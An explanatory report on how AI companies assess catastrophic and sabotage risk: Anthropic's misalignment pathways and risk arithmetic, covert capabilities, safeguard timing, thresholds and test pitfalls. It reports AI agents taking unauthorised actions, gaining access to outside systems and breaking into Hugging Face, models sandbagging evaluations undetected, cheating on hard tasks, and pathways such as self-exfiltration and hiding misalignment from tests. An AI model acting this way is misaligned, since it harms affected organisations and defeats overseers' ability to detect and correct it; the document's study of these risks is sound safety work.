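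Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and introduced much of the structure that later versions use. Anthropic distinguished two ways a model could be dangerous. A model with a coherent misaligned goal would pursue it across many situations and try to keep it secret. A model with context-dependent misalignment would adopt a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations, and elsewhere would do nothing to advance or hide it.

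Anthropic gave three reasons to think that Opus 4.6 had no coherent misaligned goal: its training was unlikely to produce one, tests found no sign of one, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide one from those tests. The company considered none of these reasons sufficient alone. It added that ambitious harm would be very difficult with the company's safeguards in place, because the model had limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out long, complex plans.

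Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score its training tasks from 0 to 100 for how strongly they might reward seeking power or influence in the wider world. No score exceeded 18, though the scoring failed for a few tasks. Researchers also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, and found that small changes to normal training did not readily make a model consistently or subtly misaligned. In one experiment, they had to add intensive training to stop the model from revealing its objective. But these experiments mostly used models weaker than Opus 4.6, and weaker models might be worse at hiding their objectives.

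Anthropic also argued from experience. People had used Opus 4.5 widely without seeing warning signs of a coherent misaligned goal, and Opus 4.6 was similar in training and ability. Anthropic acknowledged that this argument doesn't extend to all future models. It would also fail if a model had dangerous goals but waited to act on them because it could not risk getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely because it would have expected to notice some intermediate failures first. It used the same structure in its company-wide report that month.

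In April, the company concluded that the risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released. These findings are compatible because Mythos Preview was also much more capable, did more work without supervision and was better at getting around restrictions. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does three times as much damage each time, expected harm rises by half.

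Anthropic organised the April assessment around whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. It gave less weight to experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger jump in ability than previous releases. It also set aside routes to harm through outside customers, since only a few had access. Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors posed significant risks at the time, but it said the same standard of care would not be good enough for more capable models.

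The April update also describes how a model might become misaligned by accident. Training might reward a bad habit directly, or reward a mild one that grows into something worse in other situations. A model might also keep a habit from its initial training on large amounts of text. Anthropic thinks this explains the blackmail in Claude models, but it considers these habits less dangerous because they are unlikely to be strategic or consistent. The most difficult case is a model that reasons in a misaligned way but deliberately produces harmless-looking output, because nothing wrong would appear in its training data.

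### How the August argument adds up

The August report covers Mythos 5 and Model 2 as of 15 July, and breaks the argument into eight main claims.

Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it can influence what the model produces and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. This definition covers thoughts that nobody can yet observe, but not honest mistakes.

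The risk is the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic should expect from such computations after its safeguards have done their work. Part of that total comes from eight "pathways":

1. holding back effort across safety research, known as sandbagging
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. leaving hidden flaws in code that would help future misaligned models
4. corrupting the data used to train future models
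5. copying itself out of the company and operating independently
6. running inside the company for a long time without authorisation
7. undermining research at other large AI developers
8. undermining decisions in major governments.

The rest comes from pathways that are not on the list, and from misalignment that a person or another model engineered deliberately. So:

Total risk = risk from the eight pathways + risk from other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

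Anthropic then divides the risk from the eight pathways by the kind of misalignment behind it. Some misalignment is known, meaning there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, showing up across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, arising so rarely that training and testing could plausibly miss it. For each kind:

Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

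The table gives Anthropic's judgement of each factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm | Low when combined with probability | Low |

Anthropic considers the harm from known misalignment low because the bad behaviour it has seen looked like a model trying too hard to finish its task. When it made that judgment, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the records of a British government test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It later examined the incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

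The company uses four arguments to judge how likely pervasive misalignment is. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in deliberately producing misaligned models and on how it trained these particular models. Combining all four, it concludes "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the arguments are fairly independent, but a model that was good at hiding its misalignment would weaken several of them at once.

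The case for mitigation is partly that a model would probably have to misbehave many times to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic expects to notice at least one attempt and step in. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 10% chance of detection, Anthropic would have an 88% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.9^20). The chance would be much lower if whatever hid one attempt also hid the others.

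Repetition helps less with irreversible harm, so Anthropic argues separately that it would probably notice and contain a model that copied itself out of the company or ran inside it without permission. Mowshowitz was not convinced, and saw no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would not be quite bad. He also doubted that dangerous misbehaviour would stand out from the misbehaviour Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

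### What if models can hide?

Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control them. Its evidence is that the models do poorly in tests of related skills, such as reasoning without writing it down and disguising what they are doing.

An example with invented numbers shows why the claim matters. Suppose that, before testing, a model has a 10% chance of being pervasively misaligned, and that tests would reveal the misalignment nine times out of ten and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 1%, or 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90). But if the model could always hide its misalignment, the chance would still be 10% after a clean result.

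The next table uses those two probabilities in Anthropic's formula, with harm measured in arbitrary units. If the models can hide, safeguards should catch less, so the unmitigated shares go up too.

| Kind of misalignment | Models cannot hide well | Models can hide well |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.01 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.10 × 100 × 0.9 = 9.0 |
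| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.1 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.3 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.8 |
| Total for the eight pathways | 0.9 | 11.2 |

In this example the risk is about 12 times as high if the central claim is false, and most of the increase comes from pervasive misalignment, which Anthropic considers the least likely kind.

Doubt about the claim can therefore account for most of the expected harm even when the claim is probably true. If there is a 10% chance that it is false, the expected harm is 1.93 units (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 11.2), more than double the 0.9 in the reassuring case. About 58% of the 1.93 comes from the chance that the models can hide. If the assessor's doubt increases to 20%, the expected harm rises to 2.96, even though no model has behaved any worse. So a company can have good reason to raise its risk rating just because it has become less certain of the claim.

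Mowshowitz thinks the central claim is probably true for now, but he points out that most of the evidence comes from tests. A model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test and do badly on purpose, so a poor score on those abilities is weaker evidence than a poor score on, say, chemistry. When testers told OpenAI's Astra to underperform, it sometimes did so undetected. This suggests that at least one leading model already has some of this ability, though Astra was following an instruction rather than choosing to underperform.

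Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It concedes that if they do, many of its other claims would also fail.

### When nobody has seen a problem

Much of the argument relies on a lack of evidence of misalignment, which can be good reasoning. In the example above, a clean test cut the probability from 10% to 1%. The size of the drop depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem, and on whether the testers looked where a problem would show up.

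*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems in January 2026. Anthropic did not discover this until August, so it was unaware of the incident when it published its case for Opus 4.6 in February. The incident shows that evidence of a serious event can sit unnoticed in a company's records for months. It does not show that the model had hidden goals, since Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

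The distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment may also be less reassuring than it looks. Mowshowitz notes that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a lot, rather than an obscure phrase or an unusual task. Tests would then rarely reveal the misalignment, though it would appear when the stakes were highest. Anthropic partly accepts this, admitting that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

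Another of its admitted limitations is that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow, which Mowshowitz expects. A model that understands that a harmful plan would probably fail has a reason not to try it, so it may behave well until it can succeed. Good behaviour by earlier models would then be weak evidence of how the first model able to carry out the plan would behave.

### Harm that the argument leaves out

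Anthropic claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways not on its list add little risk. Its reason is essentially that it thought carefully and these were the pathways it found. Mowshowitz considers the list useful but rejects the claim that it is sufficient. Anthropic chose the eight pathways and then worked out how to deal with each, so its success on them is a poor guide to how it would handle one it had not thought of.

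The list's history gives some support to both sides. Anthropic substantially revised its threat models after the pilot, which shows that outside criticism can find gaps. The eight pathways in the August report are nearly the same as those in February, which could mean that the list is good or that nobody has looked hard enough for a ninth.

Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic concentrates on harm a model does on purpose. He thinks the events at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in involved mostly incidental harm, including accidental corruption of the process that trained the models. A model could damage safety research this way without having any goal related to that research.

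Anthropic's definitions address part of this objection. In April, Anthropic counted harm that was a side effect of a misaligned action, and in August it again included harm that the model did not intend. But it excludes harm from honest mistakes. The February threat model had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, so the argument became narrower in this respect. An AI agent that carelessly starts many other agents may not be misaligned by the August definition, even if those agents do something terrible.

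It makes sense to assess mistakes separately from deliberate harm, because a model that has made an honest mistake isn't trying to hide it, and ordinary engineering checks can catch many of them. But whether a model could cause a catastrophe by its own actions depends on both, and Anthropic's rating covers only deliberate harm.

Anthropic calls the risk of deliberately engineered misalignment low because a saboteur would have to alter a model without getting caught, and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that someone might introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than intended.

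He also found a problem with the arithmetic. The total risk is a sum, so it can't be smaller than any of its parts. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", the total must be at least "low", however strong the other arguments are. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a total of "very low". Perhaps it used "low" differently for the part than for the total, but then the two ratings are not on the same scale.

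Mowshowitz came away slightly more worried, because he had expected stronger arguments. He still thought a near-term catastrophe was unlikely, but was inclined to call the risk "medium".

### What METR and other developers add

METR has reviewed this series of arguments since the pilot. Bowman and colleagues report that METR and an internal Anthropic team both agreed with the pilot's estimate of the risk but doubted some of its reasoning and evidence. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the published version and a revised draft, with access to the unredacted text and to evidence that Anthropic had not made public. In the updated review, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

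Reviewers who see only the company's own report, as Jurkovic and colleagues did in August, can find a gap in the reasoning, but they can't check how well the company tested its models' ability to hide. When so much of an argument depends on one claim, access to the evidence for that claim is probably more useful than a close reading of the rest.

OpenAI has put more emphasis on comparing the behaviour of different models. It found that Astra misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this does not show that the risk fell, because Astra was also much more capable. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows that a better-behaved model can still be riskier.

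The exploratory levels for undermining human control in Google DeepMind's framework cover roughly the same abilities as Anthropic's central claim. A model that clearly lacked those abilities would need less scrutiny of its inclinations. *Risk Areas* summarises two lines of defence described by Google DeepMind's researchers. The first is to align the model better, for instance by using AI to help people supervise it. The second is to limit the harm if that fails, through measures such as monitoring and restricted access. Google DeepMind, too, treats mistakes as a separate problem that standard safety practices can handle.

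The broadest outside evidence comes from a METR pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", running without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one, but could not have made it very robust. METR also looked at 44 documented cases of misalignment, and found that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

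That conclusion is reassuring about the risk of an agent holding out against a company trying to shut it down. It is less informative about an agent that quietly does bad safety research, because METR excluded indirect ways of undermining human control from the pilot. Several of Anthropic's eight pathways are probably indirect in this sense.

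## How do these verdicts decide when safety and security work is done?

A verdict usually sets the deadline for a working safeguard, but work has to start much earlier because filters and defences against theft take months to build and models keep improving in the meantime. Anthropic was already preparing its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and first used them 20 months later. OpenAI had far less notice with Astra. Within days of testing the model, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities, and it then had to pause some of its own work on Astra until its security was strong enough.

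### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, its developer will have specific safeguards in place. A company can make this promise without knowing when such a model will arrive, and it does not have to pay for extensive safeguards while its models are weak.

Anthropic built its first policy on this idea in 2023. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely followed the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Claude 2, then the company's latest model, needed ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of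 being able to copy itself and keep running without help.

Some ASL-3 safeguards had to be ready before Anthropic trained such a model, since a thief could misuse the weights even if the company never released the model. Others had to be ready before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff. If the safeguards were late, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to. It also refused to count rivals' models as part of the existing danger, so a careless competitor could not lower the standard. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

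### What ASL-3 required

By May 2025, Anthropic had split ASL-3 into a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. A model that reached the threshold for known weapons needed both.

For deployment, Anthropic had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe. It had to use several layers of defence, have experts attack them, and fix any breach quickly. It also had to decide in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working.

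For security, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own employees, and against states' untargeted campaigns. It expected this work to occupy roughly 5–10% of its staff. The standard did not cover states that singled out Anthropic, or about ten private groups with similar resources. Anthropic excluded these attackers because further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. The level of security therefore depended on a second verdict, that the model was still well below the next threshold.

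Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes classifiers, smaller AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block those that would help with weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At ten megabytes a second, for example, copying out one terabyte of weights would take about 28 hours, which would give the security team time to notice.

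Anthropic did much of this work before any verdict required it. In October 2024, it published plans for four layers of protection against misuse. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released early the next year, did not need ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic went ahead with the work because it thought a model in the near future might need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it still had not established that the model needed the protections.

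If Anthropic had waited for Opus 4's test results before starting safety and security work, it would probably have had to delay the release or find a stopgap. Its policy allowed temporary measures, such as blocking answers or switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, as long as they gave the same assurance. If those failed, the company would have had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

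### How early does the warning have to come?

Suppose a safeguard takes *L* months to build, the developer tests its models every *I* months, and capability doubles every *d* months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger in one test and crosses it the next day. The developer finds out *I* months later and then needs *L* months to build the safeguard. By then, capability has grown by a factor of 2^((*L* + *I*)/*d*).

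For the safeguard to be ready before models become dangerous, the trigger has to be lower than the danger level by at least that factor. With *L* = 9, *I* = 3 and *d* = 4, capability doubles three times in 12 months, so the factor is 8. The developer has to start building the safeguard when its models are one-eighth as capable as the ones it worries about. The table shows how the factor changes with different assumptions.

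| Months to build (*L*) | Months between tests (*I*) | Doubling time in months (*d*) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 64 |
| 9 | 6 | 4 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1.7 |

The factor depends heavily on the doubling time, which is hard to predict. The AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. That change raises the factor from 2.8 to 5.9 if the other numbers stay as in the first row, so a company that had relied on the November estimate would have had less than half the buffer it needed.

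The last row describes a developer that has already built the safeguard and only needs to switch it on. A developer that stops improving its models while it builds the safeguard needs the same small buffer, because the buffer only has to cover the wait for the next test.

The safety buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy made sense only because the company had promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power it would have taken to train an equally good model without any improvement in methods. It would test a model after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months, and it aimed to set its triggers at one-sixth of the danger level. A model just under the trigger at one test could be at nearly four times the trigger by the next, which left a factor of only about 1.5 before the danger level. If effective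 compute doubled every four months, that margin would last about ten weeks, much less than the nine months in the example.

Setting a trigger at one-sixth of the danger level also proved very hard, because a developer has to know where the danger level is and how test scores change with effective compute. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It replaced the fixed number with informal forecasts.

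At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had found that the short interval encouraged rushed work. In the example, the longer interval raises the factor from 8 to 13.5. Lengthening it could still have been the right decision, because the formula assumes every test gives the correct answer, and a rushed test is more likely to miss something.

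### Why Anthropic replaced most of the fixed requirements

Even a large buffer is not enough if nobody knows how to build the safeguard. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited a RAND report on SL5, a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

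Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time its models needed such protection. Instead, it found that they had moved slowly and begun to put competitiveness and economic growth first. Its own thresholds had also proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

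Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Security against theft by states is now only a recommendation for the industry, although Anthropic had expected, under the earlier policy, to require it for more capable models.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for its own future work, and publicly grades itself on them. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Another was to launch ambitious security research projects, which it had done by April 2026. Staff can work towards these goals without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. But Anthropic does not regard them as hard commitments, so it can miss one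 without having to stop anything.

Anthropic's risk reports are meant to show how what the company does differs from what it recommends. In each report, it has to explain why it thinks the benefits of going ahead justify the risks.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past its automated-research threshold. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, in which case it must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless rival, the situation Anthropic was worried about when it rewrote the policy. In the current version, the company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

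In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as rather negative. They thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else, but a report that admits high risk and defends the release anyway would attract less attention.

They became more positive on closer reading. Since its second version, the policy had contained a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the old promise was weaker than it looked. The old rules also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did accept ASL-3 before it was sure it had to, but it could afford ASL-3, and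 nobody has seen what it would have done if it couldn't.

### When a verdict lets work wait

If a model cannot do much harm, its developer can reasonably postpone some safety work. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out sabotage, but adds that the argument "may initially be relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would probably need to restrict what models can reach inside the company, monitor them, and show that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

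While models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, developers can save effort by relying on that inability and putting off the study of models' inclinations. But evidence about a model's inclinations is easiest to trust when the model is bad at hiding them. A developer that waits until it can no longer rely on inability will have to collect that evidence from models that may be able to fake it.

The errors Anthropic disclosed with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 are a more concrete example. Anthropic considered them tolerable "for a model at this capability level", but said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It had little time to do so, because by mid-July its staff were relying heavily on Model 2, which outscored Mythos Preview on CoBench.

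A company can also do the work when the verdict would allow it to wait. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a written case showing that the company had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals for any model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, so the policy did not require a case. It published its *Sabotage Risk Report* anyway, because ruling out that a model had reached the threshold had become difficult and more subjective than it liked. When it launched the previous model, it had promised to publish such a report.

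### OpenAI's two gates

OpenAI's rule is simpler. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. A model rated Critical must also have them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI can keep training a High model while it builds the safeguards, so a late safeguard delays only the release. If the model is Critical, a late safeguard can hold up the research itself, which makes it much more important to anticipate when a model will reach that level.

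OpenAI had some warning before its models reached High in cybersecurity. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though each new model might reach that tier. Two months later, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

OpenAI had less time with Astra. When it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, it was still introducing stricter controls for its most capable models, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also had monitors read Astra's chain of thought whenever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests, so that its security team could interrupt risky actions.

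By 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered good enough for release. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

The delay was short partly because OpenAI was improving existing safeguards, which it had strengthened with each launch since February. But OpenAI also decides what counts as "sufficiently" reducing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 critique, said it was very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. Without a standard set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI finished the work in 25 days or settled for what it could do in that time.

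In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A model can therefore miss its release date because of how it behaves, even if it is no more capable than a model already on sale.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer because AI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but some of its training was paused too while OpenAI improved isolation and monitoring.

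OpenAI then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls but held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that the largest planned run was on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

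These pauses overlapped with the delays to Astra, but the Critical verdict did not cause them all. OpenAI had not rated any model Critical when the break-in happened, so its rule about safeguards during development did not yet apply. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, the company already had the safeguards it needed but was not using them in the test that went wrong. A rule that requires safeguards only at release allows such tests to run without them until a model reaches the next tier.

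The incident also led OpenAI to test models on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets planted in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

### What the law requires

When Anthropic wrote its first policy, no law required it to assess catastrophic risk. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules, partly modelled on AI companies' frameworks.

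| | Timing | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments when releasing a new model; regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
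| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The underlying duties in the AI Act began in August 2025, and enforcement powers followed a year later | Companies that sign the code assess severe risks before release, decide whether they are acceptable, report to the EU's AI Office, and keep the assessment up to date |

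The code is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's risk reports contain broadly the information that companies must give authorities in California and the EU.

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model that still poses an unacceptable risk after safeguards until further measures have reduced that risk. If OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it records its reasons and the conditions that might invalidate them. Recording these conditions in advance could help the company decide when to reassess the risk.

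These rules require developers to assess their models on a schedule but let them set most of the thresholds themselves. A company can change its framework, but in California it has to publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

### Do companies move the thresholds?

Critics accuse developers of rewriting their thresholds as models approach them. Several changes at Anthropic fit this description:

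- In 2023, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered ASL-3. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing, because it no longer thought such abilities needed ASL-3.
- In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. It reached ASL-3 two months later.
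- In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insider from the Security Standard. It argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that the main danger was large numbers of users getting past the filters.
- In February 2026, it removed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, two weeks after announcing that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it.

The threshold for automated research has changed twice more since then. In April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. The difference is large. If methods and computing power normally improve training ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). In the February survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent already thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, so if the threshold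 had referred to productivity, the company might have had to declare it crossed.

In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

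OpenAI has faced similar criticism. When it updated its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. One critic quoted in Fortune (2025) accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the update. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its usage rules or leave it to regulators.

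The developers reply that nobody can write a good definition for models that do not exist yet. In 2023, Anthropic compared its task to building an aeroplane while flying it, and promised to revise the policy as it learned more. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky makes the same point about revisions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but acknowledges that readers could easily have thought the commitments were binding. Not every change has loosened the rules. The April revision also added a second way to cross the automated-research threshold, by having models that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 protections throughout.

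Both explanations predict that companies will rewrite a threshold just as a model gets close to it, because that is when a company discovers what is wrong with the wording and also when the old wording would burden it most. The timing of the changes therefore cannot show which explanation is right. Judging each new model by both the old and new wording for a while would provide better evidence. If the verdicts were the same, the change would have made no difference to the safeguards. If they differed, the company would have to explain why the old threshold was wrong, and readers could judge that explanation.

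## How can an assessment be wrong when it is made?

A verdict can already be too reassuring or too alarming when a developer publishes it. A model looks safer than it is if the testers fail to draw out its full ability, or if it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. It looks more dangerous than it is if the test leaves out obstacles that a real attacker would face. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a verdict may depend mostly on tests with errors in the same direction.

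### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra training or computing budget. If testers do too little of it, the model looks less capable than it is.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured how computing budget affects progress through The Last Ones, its simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average. With 100 million, it completed about 16, and the institute saw no sign that the gains were levelling off. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the model gets less than a third of the way through the attack, when it can get halfway. Attackers can also use more tokens, since this takes money but no skill.

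Tools and repeated attempts also affect how well a model scores. In 2024, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, solved 95% of a set of hacking puzzles for secondary-school students by giving models simple prompts, ordinary hacking tools and several tries at each puzzle. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Some of the improvement came from newer models rather than better elicitation.

Outside testers may have too little time to draw out everything a model can do. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, it had less time than for earlier models and expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. The reviewers who objected to the limit of about $50 per attempt on one of Mythos 5.1's biology tests had a similar concern.

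The remedy is to run the test at several budgets and report how the score changes. On The Last Ones, each doubling of the budget added just under two steps. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Tests that stand in poorly for real work

Developers like tests that a computer can mark, because they are easy to repeat for every new model. But automatic marking may miss much of what makes the real task difficult.

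METR measured this gap in August 2025 by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough for the projects to accept without more work. It often lacked documentation or proper tests of its own. Anyone who used the 38% pass rate to judge how close models were to replacing programmers would have been too alarmed.

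A poor substitute can also make a model look too safe. Testers can check for both problems by asking people who do the real work to judge a sample of the model's results. If the experts' judgements differ from the automatic marks, the assessor knows roughly how much to discount the rest of the automatic marks.

### Saturation and contamination

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose a test has 40 tasks and a model has a 3% chance of failing each one. If the failures are independent, the model will get a perfect score about 30% of the time (0.97^40). A model with a 0.1% chance of failing each task will get a perfect score 96% of the time. The first model fails tasks 30 times as often as the second, but a single perfect score is weak evidence of which model produced it.

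Saturated tests, on which models score near the maximum, can cause errors in both directions. A developer that can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold may treat a harmless model as dangerous, and it may also fail to notice that its next model is much more capable. Anthropic's research tests were nearly saturated when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, so it had to rely more on interpretation. The model's benchmark scores showed faster progress than the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the model was below the automated-research threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model.

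Contamination occurs when a model has already seen a test's answers, usually in its training data. It inflates scores on tests of ability, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI suspected contamination when Astra scored 100% on a public exploit benchmark. On a test of behaviour, contamination could make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has read about a famous blackmail test may have learned what the good answer is.

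New questions written after the model's training data ends are the best protection against contamination, and harder questions can delay saturation. Both are expensive to write, and once a question is published, later models can train on it. Testers can keep some questions private, but then outsiders have to trust that the questions are good.

### Small or leading surveys

When tests stop being informative, developers often ask experts instead. In Anthropic's February survey, none of 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 was likely to become a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Even with perfect questions and a random sample, up to 17% of Anthropic's staff could have held the opposite view (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05).

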